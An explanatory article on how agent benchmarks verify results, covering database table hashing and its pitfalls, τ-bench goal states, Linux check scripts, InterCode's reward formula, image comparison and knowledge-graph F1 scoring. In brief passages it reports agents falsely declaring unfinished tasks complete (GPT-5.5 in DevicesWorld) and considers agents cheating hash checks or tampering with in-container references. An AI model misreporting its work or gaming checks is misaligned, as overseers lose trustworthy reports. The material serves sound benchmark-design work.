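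MySQL's simpler CONCAT function has a worse problem, since it returns NULL if any value is NULL. If the payments table had a comments column that was NULL in every row, CONCAT would return NULL for every payment, and the check couldn't distinguish a payment of 75 from one of 57.

Replacing NULL with a marker helps only if the marker never occurs in the data. OceanBase, another database, has a function that does the replacement and computes an MD5 hash in one step. Its manual warns that if the marker is "@", a missing value and a real "@" produce the same hash.

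| How the check writes a row | Two different rows | Text for both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joins values with commas | ("a,b", "c") and ("a", "b,c") | a,b,c |
| Uses CONCAT_WS with commas | (7, "555-0142", NULL) and (7, NULL, "555-0142") | 7,555-0142 |
| Replaces NULL with "@" and joins values with "_" | ("a", NULL, "b") and ("a", "@", "b") | a_@_b |

All three mistakes are easy to avoid. A check can write the length of each value before the value, so that the two rows in the comma example become 3:a,b1:c and 1:a3:b,c. It can also use MySQL's QUOTE function, which puts quotation marks around text, escapes any quotation marks inside it, and turns a missing value into the word NULL without quotation marks. CONCAT_WS can then join the results safely, because none of them is an actual NULL. Sisense's query hashes each value to exactly 32 characters before joining them, and uses a single space for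 a missing value.

Rows that should count as equal can also have different canonical forms. The database prevents some of these mismatches. For example, a column for amounts with two decimals stores 75.00 whether the agent typed 75 or 75.00, and a date column stores all dates in one format. But if the table stores dates as text, "2023-10-15" and "15 October 2023" remain different.

A column's type can affect the hash even when the values look identical. In the Exasol database, the number 123 and the text "123" have different MD5 hashes, according to *HASH_MD5* in Exasol's documentation. Different database programs can also turn the same row into different text. In *bug report*, SQLite forum user vafylec (2025) showed that SQLite's CONCAT_WS dropped empty text as well as missing values, whereas MySQL and PostgreSQL kept the empty text. If a benchmark's developers calculated the reference hashes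 in MySQL and ran the check in SQLite, correct runs could fail.

Joining the row hashes can also go wrong. MySQL's GROUP_CONCAT function joins values from many rows into one text, but by default it cuts the result off at 1,024 characters, according to a bug report to MySQL. The database issues a warning, which a program can easily ignore. An MD5 hash normally takes up 32 characters, so with commas between the hashes, only the first 31 fit in full.

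In a table with 310 rows, the check would then compare only about a tenth of the sorted row hashes. If an agent wrongly altered one row, the old row's hash would have about a 10% chance of being in that tenth, and so would the new row's hash. The check would miss about four out of five such errors.

Liu and colleagues don't specify a hash function or a row format, and Zheng and colleagues specify MD5 but no row format. Neither paper gives enough detail to tell whether any of these problems affect its benchmark.

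### Accidental collisions

Two different texts can also have the same hash by accident, which is called a collision. In the three-row example, payments of 75 and 172 have the same row hash because they differ by 97, so an agent that wrongly recorded 172 would still pass the check.

A good hash function spreads its results evenly over all possible values. With *n* bits there are 2*ⁿ* values, so the chance that a particular wrong text has the same hash as the right one is:

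*P(collision) = 1 / 2ⁿ*

An MD5 hash has 128 bits, so the chance that two different inputs share a hash is about 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸. SHA-1, another common hash function, has 160 bits, according to PingCAP's *Hash Functions*. Hashing the rows first and then the list of row hashes means a collision could happen at either step, but the chance remains negligible.

Even a much shorter hash would rarely lead a check to accept a wrong table by accident. If a check compared only the first four characters of each table's MD5 hash, which hold 16 bits, it would accept about 1 in 65,536 wrong tables. An agent that left a wrong table in every one of 300 tasks would have to repeat the whole benchmark more than 200 times before the check could be expected to accept one.

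Bad canonical forms do more damage than hash collisions because their errors are systematic. If the check uses CONCAT_WS, every agent that leaves the phone number in the wrong column will pass, however long the hash is. Bad canonical forms also tend to hide mistakes that agents plausibly make, like this one, whereas a collision would usually require an arbitrary change.

MD5 has a poor reputation in computer security because people can deliberately construct two files with the same hash. Cheating a table check would be much harder for an agent because the reference statement has already fixed one of the two hashes. The agent would need to find a wrong table that matches that hash, and no practical method for this is known.

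### Values that differ between correct runs

In LifelongAgentBench's payment task, the instruction lists the payment_id column but gives no value for it. The reference statement gives no value either, so the stored value depends on how the benchmark set up the column.

If the column numbers its rows automatically, MySQL fills in the next number. An agent that entered the wrong amount, deleted the row and inserted the payment again would normally get a later number, because MySQL doesn't reuse the first one. In the three-row example, the payment's id would be 4 instead of 3, which would make the row hash 42 and change the table's hash from 48 to 32. The agent would then fail the check even though the payment was correct.

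If the column has no automatic numbering and allows missing values, the reference statement leaves a NULL there. An agent that looked at the table, found that the last payment was number 2 and entered 3 would fail the comparison, even though its entry was more careful than the reference statement.

Leaving payment_id out of the comparison solves both problems, but the check must then count duplicate rows. If an agent records the payment twice, the two rows differ only in payment_id. Without that column they are identical, so a check that compared the tables as sets would accept the double payment. A multiset comparison would reject it, because it counts two copies of the row where the reference table has one.

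Timestamps differ because the agent and the reference statement run at different times. Sisense's query rounds times down to the second, which is enough for comparing copies of the same table but not for two separate runs. A check can ignore a column that records when the database created a row, but it has to compare the date of a hotel booking. If a guest asks for a room "tomorrow", the sandbox therefore needs a fixed date.

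Free text is harder to compare. "Guest arrives around midnight" and "Late arrival, about 12 a.m." mean the same thing, but standardizing spaces, capital letters and number formats won't make them identical. A check that ignores the note will accept both, but it will also accept a note with the wrong time.

How much a check should ignore depends on what it compares. SQLite stores a whole database in one file, and two files with the same data can differ in page size, text encoding or free space. SQLite's *5 check-ins related to "dbhash"* (2016) records the development of dbhash, a tool that computes a SHA-1 hash of the content alone. The first version also hashed the number of the page where each table begins, but a correction later that day excluded it.

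The dbhash tool works well for comparing two copies of a database, where every stored value should match. It would be too strict for many agent tasks, because a different payment_id alone would change the hash.

A check for a simulated hotel receptionist ignores much more. It runs reference SQL on a fresh copy of the hotel's database, then compares twelve tables with those the agent left, such as the ones for bookings, restaurant reservations and wake-up calls. It treats each table as a multiset of rows, leaves out a fixed list of columns and replaces some identifiers with a description:

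| Values that may differ | What the check does | Error that could pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Booking codes and other generated identifiers | Leaves them out | A record linked to the wrong booking, if no other column identifies the booking |
| Prices and taxes | Leaves them out, because the booking tool calculates them from other values | A more expensive room of the same type |
| Notes and messages | Leaves them out | A message with the wrong content |
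| Room numbers | Replaces them with the room's type and view | A different room from the one the guest asked for by number |
| Restaurant table numbers | Replaces them with the table's location | A table that is too small |

Replacing a room number with the room's features is better than leaving it out. If a guest wants a king room with a sea view, any such room will do, but a twin room facing the car park won't. A check that ignored the number would accept either kind of room, while one that required the same number would reject every suitable room except the one in the reference answer.

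Listing the columns to leave out is also safer than listing those to compare. If the hotel's developers add a column and forget to update the check, the check will compare the new column, and any harmless variation in it will cause correct runs to fail, which the developers will probably notice. With a list of columns to compare, the check would ignore the new column, and wrong values in it could go unnoticed for years.

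### What a list of differences adds

A hash can't show where two tables differ, so the hotel check lists the differing rows instead. If *E(r)* and *A(r)* are the numbers of copies of row *r* in the expected table and the agent's table, the check reports:

*missing copies of r = max(E(r) − A(r), 0)*

*unexpected copies of r = max(A(r) − E(r), 0)*

The run passes if both are 0 for every row. For the agent that typed 57 instead of 75, the list would contain one missing payment of 75 by member 102 and one unexpected payment of 57 by the same member, so a reader would see the mistake immediately.

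A list of differences can also expose a faulty check. In the payment example, an agent that entered the wrong amount gets a table hash of 63, and an agent whose correct payment has the id 4 gets 32. A reader can't tell from these hashes which agent made a mistake. The list would show that the second agent's row differs from the reference only in payment_id, and the benchmark's developers could then exclude that column and rerun the check.

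The list omits any difference that the comparison misses. If the check ignores a column or turns two different values into the same description, the list will be empty even though the rows differ. The list therefore helps researchers find false fails more than false passes.

To list the differences, a program needs the expected rows and not just their hash, and storing those rows could be a burden for a table with billions of them. Snowflake's function offers a compromise because it can compute a separate hash for each group of rows. One example in its manual groups orders by year, from 1992 to 1998. If only the hash for 1995 differed from the reference, a program would need to compare only that year's orders row by row. The tables in agent benchmarks are usually so small that storing all the expected rows takes very little space.

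### τ-bench's single correct outcome

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses final-state comparison for customer service. A language model plays a customer with hidden instructions, and the agent must help the customer while following a company's written rules. The benchmark has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. For each task, an annotator records the database changes a correct agent would make, and the check compares the database at the end of the conversation with the result of those changes.

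In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The correct agent returns the bottle, for which she paid 54.04, and tells her that the exchange would have saved 41.64. The database shows the return but not what the agent told her, so the score has two parts:

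*r = r_action × r_output*

Here *r_action* is 1 if the final database is identical to the goal state, and *r_output* is 1 if the agent's messages contain both numbers. A run can still pass if the agent broke the shop's rules by returning the bottle without asking the customer to confirm.

The agent's tools remove much of the variation that makes table hashes difficult to use, because they give the agent much less freedom than writing its own SQL would. In the shop, the agent can change the database only through seven tools, each a Python function that always makes the same change given the same inputs and data. When an agent returns an item, the tool sets the order's status to "return requested", so two correct agents can't word the status differently.

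The tools can't prevent the simulated customer from making different choices, though. If the instructions don't specify a payment method, the customer may choose a credit card in one conversation and a gift card in the next. Both choices are acceptable, but only one leads to the goal state.

Yao and colleagues dealt with this by rewriting the customer's instructions until they were confident that only one outcome was possible. They wrote a first version, ran an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo, read the conversation, corrected any ambiguity, and repeated this. For the shop, they ran each task more than 40 times and examined every task with a success rate at or near zero. In the water-bottle task, the customer's preference for saving money settles which of two reasonable outcomes is correct.

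An ambiguity that remains can make a good agent look unreliable. Yao and colleagues measure reliability with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. If an agent passes *c* of *n* attempts, they estimate it for that task as:

*pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)*

*C(n, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*, and the benchmark's result is the average over all tasks. GPT-4o passed about 61% of the shop's tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If a simulated customer picks one of two cards at random and the goal state contains only the first, a perfect agent would pass half of its attempts, and its chance of passing eight in a row would be 1 in 256, or about 0.4%.

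Repeated runs don't reveal every ambiguity. If GPT-4 Turbo always makes the same choice as the annotator, the task's success rate will be high even if another choice is equally acceptable. The problem appears only when a different model makes the other choice and is marked as failing. Keren and colleagues mention dozens of invalid τ-bench tasks that other researchers later identified and corrected, which suggests even careful rewriting leaves quite a few errors.

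### When several final states are acceptable

Keren and colleagues automatically generate new tasks in the style of τ-bench. To test whether a task is solvable, they give an agent the reference tool calls in random order, with some details removed, and see whether it can reach the goal state with the simulated customer's help. Success is good evidence that the goal state is reachable, but much weaker evidence that no other state would be acceptable, because these calls lead the agent towards the state the generator recorded.

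A later, harder version of the tasks has a more ambiguous and less cooperative customer and adds distracting records, such as a fully booked flight on the right route. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.82 and 0.94 on the three parts of the corrected benchmark, but between 0.28 and 0.61 on the new tasks. Most of this drop may well reflect the harder tasks, but an ambiguous customer can also make a second outcome reasonable, and a comparison with one goal state would count that outcome as a failure.

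If there are only a few acceptable outcomes, the benchmark can store a hash for each and pass a run that matches any of them. This works for a customer who could pay with either of two credit cards, but the number of combinations grows quickly. If a hotel guest would accept any of 12 free king rooms and a dinner reservation at any of 5 times on any of 3 evenings, there are 12 × 5 × 3 = 180 acceptable final states. Hashing the room type instead of the room number reduces these to 15, as long as the guest doesn't mind which king room they get.

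When a request has many acceptable outcomes, a check can test the agent's choice against the customer's requirements. If a customer asks for any morning flight to San Francisco under $300, the check could require exactly one new reservation, a departure before noon and a price below $300. It could then hash the rest of the database to make sure the agent changed nothing else.

Bookings often change other records too, however. A new reservation may reduce the number of free seats on the chosen flight, so the correct final state depends on which flight the agent chose. The check could read the flight number from the new reservation and test whether that flight meets the requirements. It would then book the same flight on a fresh copy of the starting database and compare the two final states. An agent could pass with any suitable flight, but would fail if it also cancelled another passenger's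 reservation.

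## Checking the state of an operating system

An operating system stores far more than the results of a task. To hash all of it, a program would have to include every file's path, contents, owner and permissions. If a task could involve starting a web server, the hash would also have to cover running programs, which exist only in memory.

Two correct runs would almost never produce the same hash, partly because their logs and timestamps would differ. Even if two agents each created a user account with the same password, the stored passwords would differ, because Linux adds random characters to a password before hashing it. The agents' command histories would probably differ too, and many programs give their temporary files random names. Linux also numbers running programs in the order they start, so one extra command would change the numbers of all the programs started after it.

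A check that compares database tables can leave out the few columns that vary. A Linux system has many thousands of files, and nobody could list all the ones that might change harmlessly, so check scripts test chosen conditions instead of comparing the whole system.

### Hashes of selected files

Hashing works better for a single directory. *STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test whether a task's starting state is reproducible. The benchmark has 40 tasks for personal assistants that work with files, email, calendars and notes on a Mac. Before a task enters the benchmark, a checking agent builds the task's environment twice from a clean state and compares snapshots of the two.

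For files, the snapshot program lists every file in the task's directory, sorts the list, and hashes the paths and contents. For the calendar, it hashes all events in the next 30 days. For notes, it records only the titles, so two notes with the same title but different contents would look identical.

The file snapshot also has gaps. Its command lists only ordinary files, so it misses empty directories, and the hash doesn't cover owners or permissions. This is probably good enough for comparing two environments built from the same instructions, but it couldn't show whether an agent had deleted the empty directories in LifelongAgentBench's /tmp/cleanup task. STAGE-Claw scores agents by running a program written for each task on the recorded final state, not by using these hashes.

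In LifelongAgentBench, Zheng and colleagues score each operating system task by the exit code of an evaluation script, so the paper's phrase "OS state hashing" doesn't describe the scoring. A later reimplementation, OpenJarvis' *lifelong agent env*, uses the same rule. It starts a container, runs an initialization command, lets the agent work, then runs an evaluation command and checks for exit code 0. An evaluation script could still hash a particular file as one of its conditions.

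### AgentBench's check scripts

AgentBench gives each operating-system task a list of check scripts, *f₁* to *fₙ*, which run one after another. Let *o₀* be the agent's answer and *oₖ* the output of script *fₖ*. Each script receives the agent's answer and the outputs of all the scripts before it:

*oₖ = fₖ(o₀, o₁, …, oₖ₋₁)*

The agent passes only if every script exits with code 0.

If the task is to count the files in /etc, *f₁* could count them and output 220. The next script, *f₂*, would receive the agent's answer and this number, and exit with 0 if they were equal. If the task is to change something, the scripts can ignore the agent's answer and inspect the system. Liu and colleagues can therefore use the same procedure for questions and changes.

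Exit codes are simple, but they are easy to misuse. A Bash script normally returns the exit code of its last command, so an earlier failure can disappear. Consider this script:

```
getent group devteam
test -d /var/devteam_projects
```

The first line looks up a group and the second tests whether a directory exists. If the agent created the directory but not the group, the first command fails, the second succeeds, and the script returns 0. Putting each condition in its own script avoids the problem under AgentBench's rule. Within one script, the author can add `|| exit 1` to each line, which stops the script with code 1 if that line's command fails.

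A non-zero exit code also doesn't show whether the agent failed or the check broke. If the check's author misspells a command, Bash returns 127, and a program that looks only for 0 counts this as the agent's failure. *OS-Omni* (2026), which tests agents on long tasks across several platforms, has four results instead of two: PASS, FAIL, UNDETERMINED and ERROR.

Two benchmarks can also score the same final state differently because they handle round limits differently. In AgentBench, an agent that exceeds the limit of eight rounds fails, whatever it has done to the system. LifelongAgentBench runs its evaluation script even if the agent reached the limit. An agent that created a group correctly and then kept checking its work until it ran out of rounds would fail in AgentBench and pass in LifelongAgentBench.

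Liu and colleagues tested their scripts on the GPT-4-generated tasks, which make up roughly half of the collection. They ran each task's initialization script and removed the task if the exit code wasn't 0. Then they ran an example solution, followed by the check scripts, and removed the task if the solution failed. This catches checks that reject their own example solution but not checks that are too weak, because a check script containing only `exit 0` would pass the test.

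### Running a script or storing the answer

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, publishes its own version of AgentBench's operating-system tasks. According to the institute's documentation, this version mostly compares the agent's answer with a stored one. The original check mostly ran an example script in the agent's container and compared the agent's answer with the result, so the agent could influence the reference answer.

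In one task, a program writes "succeed" to a log file every one, two or three seconds, and the agent has to find the interval. If the agent started its own program that wrote to the same file, it could change the interval that a checking script later measured. Using a stored answer avoids this problem because changes to the log don't affect the answer.

Because a stored answer can become wrong if the starting state changes, the institute's developers had to fix several things that used to vary:

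| Question | What could vary | What the developers did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many processor cores are there? | The computer running the container | Gave the container four cores |
| How many files in /home changed in the last 24 hours? | The age of the files already there | Dated those files to March 2023 before creating new ones |
| What is the system's limit on threads? | The computer running the container | Asked for the limit on processes per user instead, and set it themselves |

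A script that ran in the container could have adapted to these differences. The stored answers are harder to manipulate, but they are more likely to become wrong when someone changes the computer or the container.

In the institute's version, GPT-4 solved 36% of 25 test tasks, compared with 42.4% of 144 tasks in the original paper. The institute gives a margin of about ten percentage points for its figure, so this comparison can't show whether the new check is stricter.

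When a task requires the agent to write a command, a stored answer isn't enough, so the institute's check can run the agent's version and a reference version and compare their outputs. For example, one task asks for a command named `calc` that evaluates expressions such as 2 * (9 / 3). The check needs to use several expressions, because a `calc` that always printed 6 would pass a test with only this one.

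### A check for the "devteam" task

If a task changes several parts of the system, its check needs several conditions. In one of LifelongAgentBench's sample tasks, the agent must create a group named "devteam" and add user1, user2 and user3 to it. It must also create the directory /var/devteam_projects, restrict access to the group, and write details of the group to a log file.

Under the heading "Ground Truth Action", the paper prints three commands that create the three users. These commands do not create the group, the directory or the log file, and they are almost certainly set-up commands. In the /tmp/cleanup task, the commands under the same heading create the files that the agent is supposed to delete. In a task that asks for three new files, the printed command deletes any existing files with those names. These commands would fail all three tasks if they were used as reference solutions.

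Zheng and colleagues' samples don't include the evaluation scripts. A reasonable script for the devteam task could test these conditions:

- user1, user2 and user3 belong to the group devteam.
- /var/devteam_projects exists and is a directory.
- All three users can enter the directory.
- A user outside the group cannot enter it.
- The log file contains the name of the group and its members.

The last condition is difficult because the instruction doesn't give a location for the log file. A script could search the whole disk for a file that contains all four names, but Linux stores the members of each group in /etc/group, so an agent that wrote no log would pass. A script that looked in only one place would fail agents that chose another. The best solution is to change the instruction. If it named the file /var/devteam_projects/group.log and asked for the group's name and members, this script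 would work:

```
d=/var/devteam_projects
log=$d/group.log

test -d "$d" || exit 1
grep -qw devteam "$log" || exit 1

for u in user1 user2 user3; do
  id -nG "$u" | tr ' ' '\n' | grep -qx devteam || exit 1
  runuser -u "$u" -- test -x "$d" || exit 1
  grep -qw "$u" "$log" || exit 1
done

runuser -u nobody -- test -x "$d" && exit 1
exit 0
```

The `id` command lists a user's groups, and `grep` searches text. The `runuser` command runs another command as a particular user, so the script can test whether that user can enter the directory. The script uses "nobody", a standard Linux account with very few rights, to represent everyone outside the group.

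A weaker script might test only whether the group has the right members, the directory belongs to the group and the log exists, without checking the directory's permissions. Linux represents these with three digits, for the directory's owner, its group and everyone else. A 7 gives full access, a 5 allows reading and entering, and a 0 allows nothing. If an agent created the directory and assigned it to devteam but left the permissions at 755, the usual default, it would pass the weaker script even though every user on the system could enter the directory.

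To prevent this, the author might require the permissions to be exactly 770. That check would fail an agent that chose 2770, which is arguably better. The extra 2 makes new files in the directory belong to devteam, so members can share them more easily, and outsiders still can't enter. The script above accepts both 770 and 2770 because it tests what users can do instead of comparing the digits.

The test with "nobody" passes when `runuser` fails. If the sandbox had no account with that name, `runuser` would fail for that reason, and the test would pass even if outsiders could enter the directory. The script's author can check for this by running the script on a directory with permissions 755, which it should reject.

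The starting state can also hide a mistake. The command `usermod -G devteam user1` adds user1 to devteam but removes the user from all other additional groups. The correct command, `usermod -aG devteam user1`, keeps those groups. The sample's set-up commands create users with no additional groups, so both commands leave the same final state. On a real computer, the first command could take away an administrator's rights. A better set-up would put user1 in another group beforehand, and the check would test whether user1 was still in it.

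### Comparing lists of changed files

A check can also run the reference commands on a fresh copy of the starting state and compare the changes they make with the agent's. *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) does this for 200 Bash tasks. Some tasks require answering a question, such as how many files a directory contains, and others require making a change, such as moving a directory or adding a line to a file.

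The check makes three comparisons. It compares the list of files that the agent added, changed or deleted with the list for the reference commands. For the files on both lists, it compares MD5 hashes to see whether the contents match. It also compares the output of the agent's last command with the output of the reference. The reward is:

*R = 0.34 × s + 0.33 × (1 − erf(d)) + 0.33 × c*

Here *s* is the similarity of the two outputs (from 0 to 1), *d* is the number of changes that appear on only one of the two lists, and *c* is the share of files on both lists whose contents match. If the lists have no files in common, *c* is 1. The Gauss error function, erf, is 0 for *d* = 0, about 0.84 for *d* = 1 and almost 1 for larger *d*.

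The agent completes the task only if *R* = 1. Yang and colleagues also wanted a partial reward that reflects how close an agent came, but the formula can rank failures in an odd order. Suppose the task is to add a line to one file, and the outputs match in every case:

| What the agent did | Output | List of changes | Contents | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Added the right line | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
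| Added the right line and left one stray file | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Added the right line and left two stray files | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Added the wrong line | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Changed nothing | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.72 |

InterCode gives an agent that changes nothing a higher reward than one that edits the right file but makes a mistake, and the same reward as one that does the task but leaves a temporary file behind. An agent that damaged a hundred other files would get about the same reward as one that left two stray files. This doesn't affect InterCode's published success rates, which count only a reward of 1, but training an agent on the partial reward could teach it bad habits.

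The list of changes comes from git, a tool for tracking versions of files. Git records a file's contents and whether it is executable, but not its owner or its other permissions. Some of InterCode's tasks require the agent to set permissions. If a task required the agent to stop other users from reading a file, git would list no changes for the reference commands and none for an agent that did nothing, so that agent could pass.

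Yang and colleagues also use git to reset the files before each task. A permission change that git doesn't record could therefore persist into the next task.

Hashing the changed files can be too strict as well. In the devteam task, one agent might add user1, user2 and user3 in that order, and another might add user3 first. The devteam line in /etc/group would then list the same members in a different order, which would change the file's hash. A script that queries Linux for each user's groups doesn't have this problem.

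Before using their checks, Yang and colleagues ran the reference commands as if an agent had issued them, to make sure the commands received the full reward. Like Liu and colleagues' test of their scripts, this test can show that a check is too strict but not that it is too weak.

*DevicesWorld* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tests for both kinds of error. The benchmark has 6,140 tasks that each involve more than one device, such as reading a code on a phone and entering it in a form on a Linux computer. For tasks that are sensitive to conditions in the sandbox, Li, Geng and colleagues run the check on the intended result, which must pass, and on missing or incorrect results, which must fail. They also confirm that the set-up doesn't complete the task in advance. They repair and retest any task that fails one of these tests.

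### When the result is inside an application

Many command-line tasks leave their results in files or system settings. In a comparison of ten agent benchmarks, Liang and colleagues classify Terminal-Bench as fully based on the system's state. They classify AgentBench as only partly based on it, presumably because many of its tasks are questions.

Applications such as calendars and note-taking programs store their data in their own databases, so whoever writes a check has to know where each application keeps its data. OS-Omni's checks first collect evidence from sources such as saved files, application databases and the controls on the screen, then test it against the conditions in the task file. On a Mac, a check can also use AppleScript, a language for controlling applications, to get a list of notes or reminders from the application itself. Each check in *MacAgentBench* (2026) is a shell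 command, an AppleScript or a Python program that inspects the final state.

An agent can produce the right information but put it in the wrong place. In one STAGE-Claw task, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote a good report on a company's competitors, but it saved the follow-up appointments as a calendar file instead of creating events in Apple Calendar, and saved the notes as a text file instead of creating a note in Apple Notes. A check that looked for a calendar file with the right dates would have accepted the appointments, although the user would not have received a reminder.

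Liang and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters by having two models repeat the tasks in a version where the agent only describes its changes to the applications in text. The average score rose from 59.78 to 66.71 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 59.74 to 64.57 for Qwen3.5-Plus. They conclude that checking only what an agent writes overestimates its abilities.

The evidence for this is weaker than the averages suggest. In seven of the 80 tasks the two models did between them, the score rose by an average of 77 points because of an execution failure in the original run. Liang and colleagues attribute only 13 of the differences in score to the gap between text and real changes. In those 13 tasks the score rose by an average of 14 points, which is about 2 points when spread over all 80. The new version also made the tasks easier, since describing an appointment takes less work than creating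 one.

DevicesWorld provides stronger evidence that a check should inspect the system rather than rely on the agent's report. GPT-5.5 completed 12% of the tasks and ran out of steps or time on another 22%. It declared the remaining 66% complete, but the final state failed the check. A check that relied on the agent's report would have given it a score of up to 78%.

Li and colleagues require all of a task's conditions to hold at once for a run to pass. In their tests, about 29% of failed runs across all agents met at least one scored condition. One type of failure was declaring a task complete without confirming that the result had been saved.

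### Saving before inspecting

Work that an agent hasn't saved exists only in the application's memory, so a check that reads the disk will miss it. *ProSoftArena* (2026) deals with this in tests of 13 professional applications, including Photoshop, AutoCAD and Excel. In one task, the agent must draw a triangle in a file open in Adobe Illustrator but isn't asked to save it. After the agent stops, the check brings the Illustrator window to the front, runs a script that saves the drawing and waits two seconds. It then copies the file out of the sandbox and inspects it.

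Without this forced save, an agent that drew the triangle correctly would fail, because the file on the disk would still be blank. But if the instruction had asked the agent to save its work, the forced save would let an agent pass without saving. ComponentBench's rule that only committed choices count would suit such a task better. Whoever writes the check has to decide first whether saving is part of the task.

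The Illustrator file is in SVG format, which describes a drawing as text. The check looks for a "polygon" shape with three corners, or four if the last is in almost the same place as the first. This is a sensible definition of a triangle, but it would accept three points in a straight line and reject a triangle stored as a "path", a more general type of shape that can look exactly the same.

Pictures made of pixels need a different method. Two people who edit the same photograph correctly will rarely produce identical files, so a hash would be far too strict. For tasks in Photoshop, ProSoftArena compares the agent's picture with an expected one using the mean squared error:

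*MSE = (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²*

Here *n* is the number of pixel values, and *xᵢ* and *yᵢ* are the values at the same position in the two pictures. The agent passes if the error is below a threshold set for the task.

An average like this can hide a small but important mistake. One sample task asks the agent to remove all the birds from a photograph and adjust its colours. Suppose the photograph has 1,000 × 1,000 pixels with values from 0 to 255. If the agent leaves in a bird that covers 20 × 20 pixels and differs from the sky by 100, the error is 400 × 100² / 1,000,000 = 4. If another agent removes every bird but makes the whole picture too bright by 3, which most people wouldn't notice, the error is 3² = 9. Any threshold that accepts the brighter picture also accepts the one with the bird. A check could avoid this by measuring the error separately in the areas where the birds were.

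## Comparing answers from a knowledge graph

The answer to a knowledge-graph task is usually a set of entities, and an agent may find some of the right ones but miss others. Benchmark designers therefore have to decide whether to give partial credit.

### Triples and SPARQL

A knowledge graph consists of triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object. This small graph describes two rocket engines in five triples:

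| Subject | Relation | Object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merlin | cycle | gas generator |
| Merlin | fuel | kerosene |
| Merlin | designer | Tom Mueller |
| Vulcain | cycle | gas generator |
| Vulcain | fuel | hydrogen |

A SPARQL query is a pattern of triples with gaps. To find out who designed the engines that burn kerosene and use the gas-generator cycle, someone could write this query, slightly shortened here:

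```
SELECT ?designer WHERE {
  ?engine :cycle :gas_generator .
  ?engine :fuel :kerosene .
  ?engine :designer ?designer .
}
```

The names that start with a question mark are the gaps. The database finds every way to fill them that makes all three lines triples in the graph. Both engines fit the first line, but only Merlin fits the second, so the result is Tom Mueller.

### How agents explore the graph

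To write this query, an agent would have to know what the relations are called. Freebase has thousands of them, with names such as spaceflight.rocket_engine.designed_by, so Liu and colleagues give the agent seven small tools instead:

| Tool | Result |
| --- | --- |
| get_relations | The relations connected to an entity or a set of entities |
| get_neighbors | The entities at the other end of a relation |
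| intersection | The entities that two sets have in common |
| get_attributes | The numerical attributes of a set of entities |
| argmax, argmin | The entity with the highest or lowest value of an attribute |
| count | The number of entities in a set |

AgentBench's instructions demonstrate the tools with the same question about rocket engines. The agent follows a relation from "Gas-generator cycle" to a set of engines, which the software names #0, and another from "Kerosene" to a second set, #1. It intersects the two to get #2, follows the "designed by" relation from #2 to #3, and submits "#3" as its final answer. The agent may take at most 15 actions.

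LifelongAgentBench works the same way. Zheng and colleagues explain that each of these variables is tied to the SPARQL statement that produced it, and that the agent receives only the variable's name, not the entities in it. An agent can therefore answer correctly without seeing the answer. It can't misspell an entity's name or submit an answer it only remembers from training, because every answer has to come from the graph.

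In one of LifelongAgentBench's published tasks, the agent must find out how many characters appear on the cover of the comic *Tintin in the Land of the Soviets*. The reference solution has three actions:

1. `get_relations(m.02115h)` lists the relations of the comic, whose Freebase identifier is m.02115h.
2. `get_neighbors(m.02115h, comic_books.comic_book_issue.characters_on_cover)` finds the characters on the cover and stores them as #0.
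3. `count(#0)` counts them.

The statement behind #0 would look roughly like this:

```
SELECT DISTINCT ?character WHERE {
  :m.02115h :comic_books.comic_book_issue.characters_on_cover ?character .
}
```

An agent that chose a relation linking to all the characters in the story would probably submit too high a number. If its number equaled the correct count, it would pass by coincidence, as a wrong SQL query can. A count also leaves no room for partial credit, so an agent that found two of the three characters would submit 2 and be marked wrong.

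### Exact match, precision, recall and F1

Let *T* be the set of entities in the reference answer and *G* the set that the agent submitted. |*T*| is the number of entities in *T*, and *T* ∩ *G* contains the entities that are in both sets. Four measures are common:

- Exact match is 1 if *G* = *T* and 0 otherwise.
- Precision is the share of the submitted entities that are right: |*T* ∩ *G*| / |*G*|.
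- Recall is the share of the right entities that the agent submitted: |*T* ∩ *G*| / |*T*|.
- F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are high:

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2|T ∩ G| / (|T| + |G|)*

Suppose the reference answer is A, B, C, D and the agent submits A, B, E. Two of the agent's three entities are correct, so precision is 2/3. The agent found two of the four reference entities, so recall is 1/2. F1 is 2 × 2 / (4 + 3) = 4/7, or about 0.57, and exact match is 0.

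Liu and colleagues use F1 as the main measure for AgentBench's knowledge-graph tasks. They also report exact match of the answer sets and "executability", which is 1 if the agent's actions produce any answer, even a completely wrong one. An agent that submitted A, B, E would score 0.57 in AgentBench but presumably 0 in LifelongAgentBench, where every reward is 1 or 0, so scores from the two benchmarks aren't comparable.

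Partial credit is useful for comparing weak agents, which would otherwise nearly all score 0, but an average F1 is hard to interpret. An average of 0.5 can mean that a system answered half of the questions perfectly and got the rest completely wrong, or that it scored 0.5 on every question and got none fully right.

F1 also penalizes a missing entity and a wrong one about equally. Suppose a patient asks which medicines are dangerous to combine with their own, and there are ten. An agent that lists only nine of them gets an F1 of 18/19, and an agent that lists all ten plus one harmless medicine gets 20/21. Both scores are about 0.95, although only the first agent's mistake could kill the patient.

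A benchmark is more informative when it reports precision and recall separately. *SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge* (Smeros, Emonet and colleagues, 2026) lists both for eight entries in a competition for systems that turn questions into SPARQL. One part of the competition had 50 questions about a company's private graph. On the English versions, the system GRASP had an average recall of 0.80, a precision of only 0.44 and an F1 of 0.53. The second-placed system, ARUQULA, had a recall of 0.66, a precision of 0.64 and an F1 of 0.64. Someone who can easily discard wrong results might still prefer GRASP for its higher recall.

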